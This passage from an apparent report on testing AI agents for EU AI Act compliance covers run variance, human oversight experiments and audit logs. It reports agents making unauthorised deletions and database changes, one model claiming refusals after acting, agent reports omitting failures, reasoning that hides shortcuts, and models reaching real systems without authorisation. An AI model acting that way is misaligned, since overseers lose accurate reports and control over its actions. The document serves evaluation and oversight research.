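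The title *No Task Fails Every Time* is true of these 20 tasks, but Khurdi designed most of them to produce damage in some runs and not others. The study therefore can't show how common such failures are in ordinary office work. It also doesn't show that tasks which always fail are rare. None of the five damaging pairings from the held-out models failed every time, but with so few pairings, the true share that do could still be as high as 45.1% (one-sided 95% limit).

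Other studies have found more persistent failures. *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, reports that an agent failed one of 32 scenarios in all five runs. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test on aircraft emergency procedures, agents often failed the same items again when they repeated a task, possibly because those items were hard. Even failing every run doesn't prove that the next run will fail. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) makes this point about its own four-run tests, and the 95% interval for the failure rate after four failures in four runs is 39.8% to 100%.

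Khurdi calls one-shot audits "structurally blind" in the subtitle. This overstates the result, because a single run would have caught 20% of the problems in the development models. Khurdi also concludes that testing before release can't certify an agent, and recommends a check at the moment of each irreversible action. The check is a good idea, but the arithmetic only shows that a few runs are not enough to certify an agent. A company that can run its most dangerous task 400 times can learn a lot from the results.

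### Counting the runs correctly

A tester who wants to report "1 of 1" or "0 of 16" has to know how many runs took place. Khurdi found that the original test software automatically restarted a task up to five times after an error and kept only the last attempt, so a result that looked like one run could have been the fifth try. Khurdi turned this feature off.

Testers should also check the state record before they discard a crashed run, because the agent may have caused damage before the crash. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and leaves out runs that failed because of the infrastructure, such as an account running out of credit, so that the agent isn't blamed for those failures. But on one AgentRelBench task, Mistral Small 24B caused damage in 10 of 16 runs, and nine of those ten ended in an error after the damage was done. Leaving out every run that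 ended in an error would have reduced the result to 1 of 7.

### How much do whole scores move?

Most published results are averages over many tasks, which vary less between runs than the result on any one task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words), and ran each combination ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 runs.

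Across combinations, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even with the temperature set to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, one agent still scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that papers often report improvements of two or three points from a single run, and such a gain could be luck.

Results also varied widely between runs on the same problem, which the average did not show. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems in a typical run. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. Only the last figure is close to what a buyer would understand by "can be relied on to fix this".

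Scores varied much more on LiveMCPBench, one of the benchmarks that Vaghasiya and colleagues checked. They ran the same model on the same 95 tasks 23 times, and the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of this variation came from the marking. For every run, a language model wrote new marking criteria for each task and then judged the agent's work against them, so the score could change even if the agent did the same thing. Vaghasiya and colleagues didn't measure this effect separately from variation in what the agent did, which they could have done by marking one stored set of transcripts several times.

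Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) did make that separation in *MM-ToolSandBox*, a study from Apple, and found much less variation. Their benchmark has 258 scenarios that require an agent to read images and use software tools. They repeated the whole test three times for each of two models, and separately had the judge mark the same transcripts three times. The standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) was at most 1.21 points in either case, and the repeats didn't change the models' ranks. Both models had scored 41.5% in the main results, more than five points from the nearest models above and below, so a one-point shift was unlikely to move either model past those neighbours.

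The gap between the best and worst scores tends to grow with the number of runs, which makes the standard deviation a fairer comparison.

| Study | Tasks in each run | Repeats | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaghasiya and colleagues | 95 | 23 | 5.4 points |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 500 | 10 for each combination | 0.7 to 1.8 points |
| Ma and colleagues | 258 | 3 for each of two models | 0.7 and 1.2 points |

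Three repeats give only a rough standard deviation. Still, the studies don't really contradict each other. A score based on several hundred tasks and a consistent judge may vary by only a point or two between runs, in which case one run is enough to separate a 48% model from a 41% model but not from a 47% one.

### Repeats or new tasks?

Repeating the same tasks may not be the best use of extra runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each. On average, models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Repeating those problems added almost no information about the score.

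They separate two sources of uncertainty in a score. One is the choice of problems, since another 99 might have been easier or harder. The other is the variation between runs on the same problem. With N problems and R runs of each, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

variance of the score = (B + W/R) / N

where B measures how much the success rate differs between problems and W measures how much results vary between runs of the same problem. More repeats reduce only W/R, while more problems reduce the whole expression. Even with unlimited repeats, the variance can fall by a factor of no more than 1 + W/B.

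That factor was 1.34 for the median model and 1.71 for the most variable one. A confidence interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. Running every problem five times would narrow the median model's interval by about 11%. Doubling the number of problems would narrow it by 29% and take far fewer runs.

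The formula also shows why testers shouldn't treat all the runs as independent. Zhou and colleagues had 495 runs for each model and prompt but only 99 problems. Treating the runs as independent made the interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard were too close to separate.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) give the same advice for a fixed number of runs in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. In their example of 400 runs, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error (the typical error in the average) 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. But they needed at least 8 to 16 runs per task to measure how consistent an agent was, and 32 or more on complex reasoning tasks.

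The benefit of repeats depends on the agent and the task. On the hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, Mustahsan and colleagues attributed about 70% of the variation in GPT-4o's results, and about 37% in GPT-5's, to differences between runs of the same question. The programming study used a low temperature and asked for a single answer instead of a long series of actions, both of which probably made the results more stable. Zhou and colleagues say their limits may not hold at higher temperatures.

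This study and Khurdi's found a similar pattern, although their advice seems to conflict. In AgentRelBench, all the damage across all runs came from five of the 60 pairings of held-out models and tasks. *AgentLens* shows that an average can hide such variation. Over five runs, the agent's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet 16 of the 32 scenarios passed a formal check in some runs and failed it in others.

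An average is useful for choosing between two products, but a legal duty may depend on the few tasks where the agent sometimes does something serious. The tester should therefore start from the question the row is meant to address.

| Question | Best use of extra runs |
|---|---|
| How often does the agent fail across the work that employers give it? | New tasks, with one or a few runs each |
| How often does it delete files without approval in this situation? | Repeats of the same task |
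| Is the new version better than the old one? | The same tasks for both, and as many as possible |
| Does it "perform consistently", as Article 15 requires? | Several runs on each of many tasks |

Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeats become worthwhile once creating and checking a new problem costs more than about 3.5 answers from the model. For each new office-agent task, somebody has to create the files, fill the database, write the pass criterion and check that the task is possible. That will usually cost much more than another run, so a sensible plan for the recruitment firm includes some repeats.

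With 100 runs, the firm could test 100 different deletion tasks once each. If it sees no failures, the upper limit on the average failure rate is 3.6%, provided it chose the tasks at random from the kind of work it cares about. But if one of those tasks had the 15.6% failure rate that Khurdi measured for Claude Opus 4.6, a single run would probably not reveal it. If the firm instead runs one task 100 times and sees no failures, the same 3.6% limit applies to that task, but the firm learns nothing about the others.

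A compromise is to run 60 tasks once each, then repeat the two with the worst possible consequences 20 times each. If no run fails, the upper limits on the failure rate are 6.0% for the average across tasks and 16.8% for each of the two repeated tasks. The firm should choose those two tasks before it sees any results. If it repeats a task because the agent failed it, it should leave the first failure out of the new estimate, since that failure prompted the repeats. In Khurdi's study, Qwen3 32B damaged the database in 3 of 8 early runs of the approval task but in 1 of 16 later ones.

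### Runs that somebody picked out

People tend to share the runs that surprise them. An agent that deletes files without approval in 1% of runs has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 300 runs. A reader who sees only a transcript of the deletion would count one failure in one run, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of 2.5% to 100%. If the researchers had seen three such failures in 300 runs, the correct interval would be roughly 0.2% to 2.9%.

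The selected transcript still proves that the behaviour can occur, which may justify a safeguard if the behaviour is serious. But it can't support an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs unless the researchers also report how many runs they made and how many had the same result.

Companies can make a system look better by publishing its best run. Luck can have a similar effect even when nobody intends to mislead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one agent setup beat another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, helped by a lead of 0.300 on a single task. Neither setup was run again, so nobody could tell whether the lead would recur.

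People may also explain a striking run in ways that the run can't support. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers' aims. It argues that many of these studies report that a model sometimes behaved badly, but don't compare this with a situation where the suspected motive was absent. Randomness alone will produce some imperfect behaviour, so a few bad runs aren't enough to show intent.

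The same caution applies to the office agent's incomplete report. The agent may have concealed the failure, or it may write poor summaries. To tell which, the testers could compare how often its reports omit successful steps and failed ones. If it omits one step in 20 whether or not the step succeeded, there is no sign of concealment. If it almost never omits a success but omits half of its failures, concealment becomes more plausible, though the agent may instead have failed to recognise the error message. The omission matters to the employer in every case, but the remedy depends on the cause.

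### Models that change behind the same name

An earlier run may describe a model that the provider no longer serves. Many companies use models through a provider's online service, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that providers can change the model, its safety rules or the computers it runs on without changing the address those companies use. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model named in a company's compliance documents may then differ from the one its customers get.

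These changes seem to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 hosted model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes are "pervasive". Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to possible answers, because a sudden shift suggests that something has changed. Most of the changes were inferred without confirmation from the provider, and a shift in probabilities doesn't show that the model became less safe. But the check costs only an estimated $0.14 a year, and a company can use it to decide when to repeat its more expensive tests.

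Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) got results in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* that didn't recur a month later. They built a system that uses GPT-4o to look for weaknesses in economic studies and tested it on 11 flaws they had planted. They also tested a simpler version that asks the model about everything at once.

| Version | Flaws found in June 2026 | Flaws found in July 2026 |
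|---|---|---|
| Full system | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Single question | 5 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Zhang and colleagues ran the same code in June and July. The full system looked more than twice as good as the simpler one in June, but slightly worse than it in July. In July they tried the general model name "gpt-4o", which can point to different versions over time, and a dated version that should stay fixed. Neither reproduced the June scores.

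This difference doesn't prove the model changed, and Zhang and colleagues say they can't establish the cause from their records. Three July runs on a larger set of 33 flaws agreed on all but one, so ordinary variation between runs seems unlikely to explain such a large difference, though it remains possible. They rightly report the July results with the dates and exact model names.

Repeating a test once won't reveal whether a model has changed. If an agent fails 15.6% of the time, there is a 13% chance that it passes one run in June and fails one in July even if nothing has changed. The recruitment firm would do better to keep a small set of tests, run each several times when it first approves the agent, and repeat the set at regular intervals. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends blocking an update until it passes such tests. This works if the firm can keep using the old version in the meantime,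 but an unannounced change reaches its customers before anyone has tested it.

### Wording for a single run

The table should show how a single run came to be included, because a planned run supports different claims from one selected afterwards.

| What happened | Wording for the table | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The only planned run was clean | "The agent asked before 1 of 1 deletions, in 1 run. Failure rates of up to 97.5% are compatible with this result." | Observed once |
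| The only planned run failed | "The report omitted 1 of 1 failed steps, in 1 run. Omissions can occur under these conditions; their rate is largely unknown." | "Omissions can occur": observed once. "The report lists every failed step": contradicted |
| Somebody selected the run, and the total is known | "The agent deleted files without approval in 3 of 300 runs. The attached transcript is one of the three." | Estimated with an interval |
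| Somebody selected the run, and the total is unknown | "The agent deleted files without approval in a selected run. No rate can be estimated." | "This can occur": observed once |
| The test software crashed before the deletion | "The run ended before the agent reached the deletion. The state record shows no changes." | Not tested |

Each entry needs the date of the run as well as the usual test conditions. It shouldn't use words such as "reliably", "consistently" or "usually", because they describe a rate, which a single run can't establish.

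If the firm later repeats the approval test nine more times under the same conditions and the agent asks for approval every time, the row's entry becomes "10 of 10 deletions, in 10 runs", and the upper limit on the failure rate falls from 97.5% to 30.8%. The firm should decide on the number of extra runs in advance, because the interval will no longer be accurate if it stops when it likes the total.

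## Human oversight: testing the model, the safeguard and the person

Suppose the recruitment firm runs its approval test 400 times, and the agent asks before every deletion. That would be strong evidence that the agent asks for approval. But Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and an employer's hiring manager could still click "approve" every time without reading the request.

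*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* by Langer, Lazar and Baum describes two ways to check compliance. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer has had suitable training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. A company could pass this check even if its overseers miss most errors. In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers count how often they notice bad outputs, step in when they should and correctly override decisions.

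Langer, Lazar and Baum themselves make a good case against relying on experiments. Someone with a background in psychology or a similar field has to design and interpret the study, and one study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion. The result may not carry over to another workplace, since the overseer of a self-driving car has to stay alert for hours while the overseer of a hiring tool may need training in ethics. New staff or a software update could also make the result outdated, and a small firm that updates its agent every month can't run a large experiment each time.

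They suggest combining checklists and experiments, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist doesn't give clear enough results. This would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result without measuring what matters, such as when it records that the overseer completed the training but not whether the training worked. A better way to save money is to work out which parts of Article 14 need to be tested with human participants.

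### Three kinds of row

Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers "are enabled" to do the five things listed there. One inattentive manager therefore doesn't put the provider in breach. But if most trained managers miss the same error because the screen hides it, the provider probably has a problem. The evidence comes from three kinds of test, and each needs its own row.

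| | Model behaviour | Safeguard | Human performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the agent stop or ask when told to? | Does the stop or approval mechanism work, whatever the agent does? | Does the overseer notice a problem and act in time? |
| Relevant points of Article 14(4) | Helps with (d) and (e) | (d) and (e) | (a) to (e) |
| Test | Type "stop" at random moments in many runs; refuse some requests for approval | Replace the model with a script that keeps trying to delete files; press stop, refuse approval, disconnect the approval service | Plant errors in realistic work and give it to people who do the job |
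| What to record | Share of runs in which the agent obeyed, with an interval | Attempts blocked by each route; time to stop; condition of the files | Share of errors caught; false alarms; time to act |

The safeguard test leaves out the model because an agent that always asks permission never tries to get past the approval mechanism, so it can't show whether the mechanism would stop an agent that did. The testers should also press stop partway through an action, such as moving a file. Point (e) requires a "safe state", and an interrupted move may leave the file in both folders or in neither.

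A system can fail one of these tests and pass the others. If the agent ignores typed instructions, the system may still satisfy point (e), as long as the stop button cuts off the agent's access to the files. But a stop button that always works won't help a manager who hasn't noticed that the agent is archiving the wrong applications. Benchmark suites mostly leave out oversight, so a firm will usually have to design its own human test.

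### Misses and false alarms

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong. Researchers who study such tasks count two things: how many bad outputs a person flags, and how many good ones. They often combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

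d′ = z(share of bad outputs flagged) − z(share of good outputs flagged)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose two overseers each review 100 bad outputs and 100 good ones. Overseer A flags 80 of the bad outputs and 20 of the good ones, so d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. Overseer B flags 50 of the bad outputs and 5 of the good ones, so d′ is 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64.

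They are about equally good at telling bad outputs from good ones, but A flags outputs on weaker evidence, which makes a large difference in practice. The lower half of the table assumes 1,000 outputs, of which 1% are bad.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs flagged in the test | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Good outputs flagged in the test | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.64 |
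| Bad outputs caught at work | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| False alarms at work | 198 of 990 | about 50 of 990 |
| Flags that turn out to be right | 4% | 9% |

If checking a flag takes five minutes, A's flags take about 17 hours to check and B's take four and a half. Catching three more bad outputs with A therefore takes more than 12 extra hours of work. That may be worth it if each bad output is a wrongly rejected applicant, but probably not if it is a misfiled CV.

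An evidence table should report both rates, since d′ alone would make A and B look interchangeable. Overall accuracy would be even more misleading, because if 1% of outputs were bad, an overseer who never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time, compared with 80% for A.

The distinction also helps the firm decide what to fix. A manager can ask B to flag more, which will raise both catches and false alarms. To raise d′, the firm has to make bad outputs easier to recognise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists poorly designed interfaces, too little viewing time and gaps in training among the reasons overseers miss cues. The provider controls at least the interface.

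The lower half of the table is based on the assumption that people behave the same way when 1% of outputs are bad as when half are. This may be too optimistic, because someone who has seen hundreds of good outputs in a row may stop looking closely.

### Experiments on overseers

The experiment closest to the office agent's situation is about programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed a visible check in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions explained that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

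Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an employer would have learned very little by asking them whether they had checked the agent's work properly.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory check, but their targeted checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35, and in five of those they misread that evidence. One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. A record that the overseer opened the file and ran some tests is therefore weak evidence of effective oversight.

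The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. The tasks were also short, and one participant said the work felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. People might check more carefully at work, or less carefully at the end of a long day.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found a hint that vigilance fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, people overseeing an agent that rarely fails will be least attentive when it does fail.

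Training in AI doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Each physician assessed six invented cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. The healthcare newsletter AI-Rx reports that mean diagnostic accuracy was 73.3% in that group and 84.9% in the other.

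About 30% of the participants never consulted the suggestions, and half the cases contained no planted error, so the effect on a physician who read a wrong suggestion was probably larger than the 11.6-point gap. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. But these physicians would all have passed a checklist item on training, and many would still have overseen a faulty system poorly.

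Article 14(4)(b) concerns awareness of automation bias, and simple warnings may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that they reduced a related effect, in which people keep making a biased system's mistakes after they have stopped using it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that the benefits of two other remedies, training overseers and showing them confidence scores, seem inconsistent, though it also cites cases where operators caught a system's errors.

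Some of the largest effects come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. A real product with that error rate might lose its users' trust fairly quickly.

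Other medical experiments found much less harm, but their percentages can mislead. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting a wrong AI answer harmed pathologists' performance in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the rate was 10% when there was an error to catch. The low overall rate is good for patients, but it mostly reflects the model's accuracy.

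*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often wrong AI advice led experts to abandon a correct judgement when estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate when the advice was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure did not change how often experts abandoned a correct judgement, but the resulting errors seemed to be larger.

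Results also vary with the setting. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they trusted them less on average. The same paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice of any kind. A recruitment firm can't apply the catch rates from any of these studies to its own staff, but it can use the same method of planting errors of known kinds and counting how many of them people catch.

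### Oversight in ordinary work

Most of these experiments test whether people can spot a bad output, but people who oversee agents do other things too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use software agents and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the task with it, watching it work and reviewing the result.

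The developers rarely watched agents in real time. They usually gave the agents small tasks and looked at the results afterwards. When one developer caught an agent going wrong, redirecting it didn't help, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. For point (e), this suggests testing whether a person can safely restart a job as well as stop it.

Their reviews often relied on shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Some skimmed, and some trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Others were much stricter, including one who read and approved every line.

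Developers who relied on passing tests would have missed the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. The interviews can't show how often this happens at work, because Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure errors. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked for Microsoft, the researchers' employer. But the study gives testers a good reason to let overseers work in their usual way. If a firm tells its managers to read every application carefully during a test, it will measure a kind of oversight that they may not practise once the test ends.

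### A robot that waits for approval

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) includes a table that links five Articles of the AI Act to parts of a control system for robots. The paper matches Article 14 to a "Human Override Interface" with three functions (approval, takeover and forced stop) and cites a 100% block rate as confirmation.

The experiment behind this figure simulated a robot in a space shared with people. Requests for medium- and high-risk actions arrived with or without human approval, which the software generated at random. The system blocked every unapproved request with the interface in place and none without it. No person took part, and Qin and colleagues say that they tested the approval gate and not human judgement. They leave a study with real overseers to future work.

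| Row | What the experiment shows | Still unshown |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Nothing | Whether a robot's agent asks, accepts a refusal or stops when told to |
| Safeguard: approval | The gate blocked 100% of unapproved requests in simulation | Physical robots; ways round the gate |
| Safeguard: takeover and forced stop | Nothing | Whether a person can take control, or halt the robot in a safe state |
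| Human performance | Nothing | Whether people approve the right requests and notice danger in time |

The 100% result therefore fills only one row. Even there it is unsurprising, because a rule that blocks requests without approval should block all of them unless the software has a bug. Checking for bugs is worthwhile, but a harder test would be to try to reach the robot's motors without going through the gate.

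Another of their results is more useful to an overseer. The system detected only 24.8% of simulated incidents in which a person came too close to the robot, partly because it is designed to monitor for people only in settings marked as shared. An overseer who relied on its alerts would not learn of the other three-quarters. The result therefore belongs in a row for Article 14(4)(a), on detecting anomalies, but it is missing from the published table.

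In the legal column, Qin and colleagues also wrongly place autonomous physical systems under the first category of Annex III, which covers biometrics. Many robots would instead come under the separate rules for machinery.

### Asking about everything

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that making an agent request approval for every action follows the letter of Article 14 but defeats its purpose. A reviewer under time pressure may approve requests without properly checking them.

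In the invented recruitment round, the agent makes one deletion, moves 52 files, closes 52 database entries and writes a report. If the manager had to approve every action, there would be 106 requests, only one of which concerns something irreversible. At 20 seconds per request, the manager would spend about 35 minutes clicking, and the dangerous request would look much like the others. This probably would not meet even the wording of Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective.

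A person who approves each action separately can also miss harm that builds up over several actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines one meeting after another, each for a plausible reason, until a student has lost all supervision. A person asked to approve any one of those refusals would probably have agreed.

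Both papers recommend deciding in advance when the agent must ask a person. Kaptein and colleagues propose software that checks each proposed action against the agent's earlier steps and calls a person only when a rule requires it. They report no experiment, and two of them work for Kyvvu, a company that develops such software. Baum and colleagues want the person in charge to write down the agent's rules, values and conditions for calling a human, then revise them after inspecting what the agent did. They argue that this fits Article 14(4), but they leave point (b), on automation bias, out of their mapping. They also admit that their approach could turn into "oversight theatre", with well-kept documents and no real control.

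*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), by contrast, argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance and reviewing outputs doesn't reliably catch them. Both reasons seem right. But the developers in the interviews rarely watched their agents, and a manager who has to watch an agent continuously gains little over doing the job themselves. Having agents ask for approval before irreversible actions, and reviewing their overall pattern of decisions every week or so, looks like a better use of people's limited attention.

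Testers can measure how well such a rule works by mixing 50 situations in which the agent should call a person with several hundred ordinary ones, then counting the missed and unnecessary calls. Some of the 50 should come from people who haven't read the rules, because people who write a rule tend to think of the cases it already covers.

How often a system needs human review also matters to the employer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed human review on 39.2% of tasks and the other on 29.6%. A buyer comparing their accuracy scores would not have expected this difference of about 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

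### What to repeat after an update

The physician trial, registered as *Trust or Verify?* with planned dates of May to July 2025, used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. The result is still informative because the researchers planted the errors and measured how people responded. But newer models may make rarer and more convincing mistakes, which overseers could find harder to catch.

A firm doesn't need to repeat all three kinds of test after every change.

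| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model | Model tests; a quick safeguard test; a human test if the new model makes different kinds of mistakes |
| The harness or the agent's permissions | Safeguard tests; model tests if the instructions or tools changed |
| The screen, the workload or the overseers | Human tests |

Model and safeguard tests can run automatically overnight, but tests of people take longer to arrange. The trials described here needed dozens of participants. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which tested a way to make physicians more careful, recruited 72.

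An employer could more cheaply plant a few errors in ordinary work. Two a week would give about 100 in a year. If managers caught 80 of them, the 95% interval for their catch rate would be about 71% to 87%, provided the errors resembled real ones and no single manager handled most of them. The employer would have to tell managers that this happens, count their false alarms as well, and remove every planted error before it could affect a real applicant. This would test managers at their usual pace and with their usual distractions, which a laboratory can't easily reproduce.

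## Transparency and auditability: the model's account and the independent record

A manager who suspects something has gone wrong will usually start with the agent's own report. In the invented recruitment run, that report left out the database entry the agent had failed to change. The testers noticed the omission only because they had locked the entry themselves, whereas an employer would have needed another record to detect it.

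Companies tend to file all of this under "transparency", but the word covers at least four duties, each of which needs its own row.

| Duty | Who needs the information | Evidence it needs | Not enough on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | Anyone who talks to the system | A visible notice wherever people meet the system, and honest answers when they ask | The model's answers |
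| Tell deployers about limits (Article 13) | The employer | Instructions whose figures match dated test results and include the failures that testers found | A manual |
| Make outputs interpretable (Articles 13 and 14(4)(c)) | The overseer | Staff who can explain sample outputs correctly | An explanation on the screen |
| Keep records that others can audit (Article 12) | The provider, the employer and inspectors | Somebody who wasn't there can reconstruct a run from the logs | A logging feature |

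COMPL-AI asks models whether they are human, which tests only the part of Article 50 that concerns honest answers. An auditor should ask for the test behind each figure published in the instructions and check that the instructions mention each known failure. The office agent's instructions, for example, should warn employers that the agent's final report may omit failed steps.

Interpretability has to be tested with people. If a ranking tool gives an applicant a score of 80, one manager might read this as an 80% chance that the applicant suits the job, and another might think the applicant ranks above 80% of the others. If only 12 of 20 managers can explain the score correctly, the firm has a problem, however detailed its technical documentation is.

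The firm could test the logs by giving them to an engineer who knows nothing about the run and asking which steps failed. If the engineer can't find the locked entry, the logs are not much use for auditing, even if they contain every event the law requires.

### When a model's own words count

People disagree about whether a model's statements should count as evidence. There is a good case for using them. The text already exists, takes almost no effort to collect and is easy to read. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal a plan that their actions alone would not.

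According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), it is typical to have one leading model monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. Cooney and colleagues used a similar method in their most successful detector of lies that models had been trained to tell.

Reasoning text could also help explain the office agent's incomplete report. If the agent wrote "the update failed, but I'll leave that out", the testers would have a strong reason to suspect concealment. If its reasoning never mentioned the error, the agent may have missed it.

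The best opposing evidence comes from AgentRelBench's approval task, in which the agent should not act on an unapproved change request. Khurdi also counted how often models made an unauthorised change but reported that they had refused.

| Model | Damaging runs on the approval task | Damaging runs in which the model declared a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 of 16 | 12 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 of 32 | 0 |
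| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 of 32 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 32 | 0 |

Refusing is the right answer to this task, so a grader who relied on Llama's replies would score all 12 of its damaging runs as safe. If the other four runs were clean, the grader would report no failures in 16 runs and a failure rate of at most 20.6%. The database shows 12 failures, which gives a 95% interval of 47.6% to 92.7% for the failure rate. More runs would have narrowed the grader's interval without correcting the scoring error.

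Khurdi had hoped to report false refusals as a general pattern among agents, but the results from GPT-OSS and DeepSeek met the study's preregistered criterion for dropping that claim. The pattern is therefore established only for one model family on one task, and it doesn't show that Llama was trying to deceive anyone.

A grader who read the log of tool calls as well as the reply might have noticed the change. Transcripts often contain both, so the evidence table should list which parts the grader used.

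Testers who check only part of the database can miss unauthorized changes. AgentRelBench is built on an older benchmark, whose checks test whether the agent reopened the incident and left the change request's status alone. Khurdi's published results include 58 damaging runs on this task. In 21 of them, the agent left the status alone but changed something else without permission, such as the request's description or closing notes. The older checks scored all 21 as successes and the other 37, in which the agent changed the status, as failures.

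The recruitment firm's testers could make the same mistake. They checked that all 52 files reached the archive, but the agent could have rewritten a candidate's notes without affecting that count. They should compare every file and database field before and after the run, and flag any change not on a list of permitted changes.

### Written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can become less useful if a developer trains the model to make that reasoning look good. For example, if the developer penalises the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as skipping a required check, the model may stop taking shortcuts, or it may keep taking them without mentioning them.

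An auditor who counted only the shortcuts the model discussed would record an improvement in both cases. A row that relies on reasoning text should therefore record whether the developer trained the model on that text, if the developer discloses this.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that leading models' visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing.

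Testers can check the reason a model gives for its actions by changing the circumstances that reason refers to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

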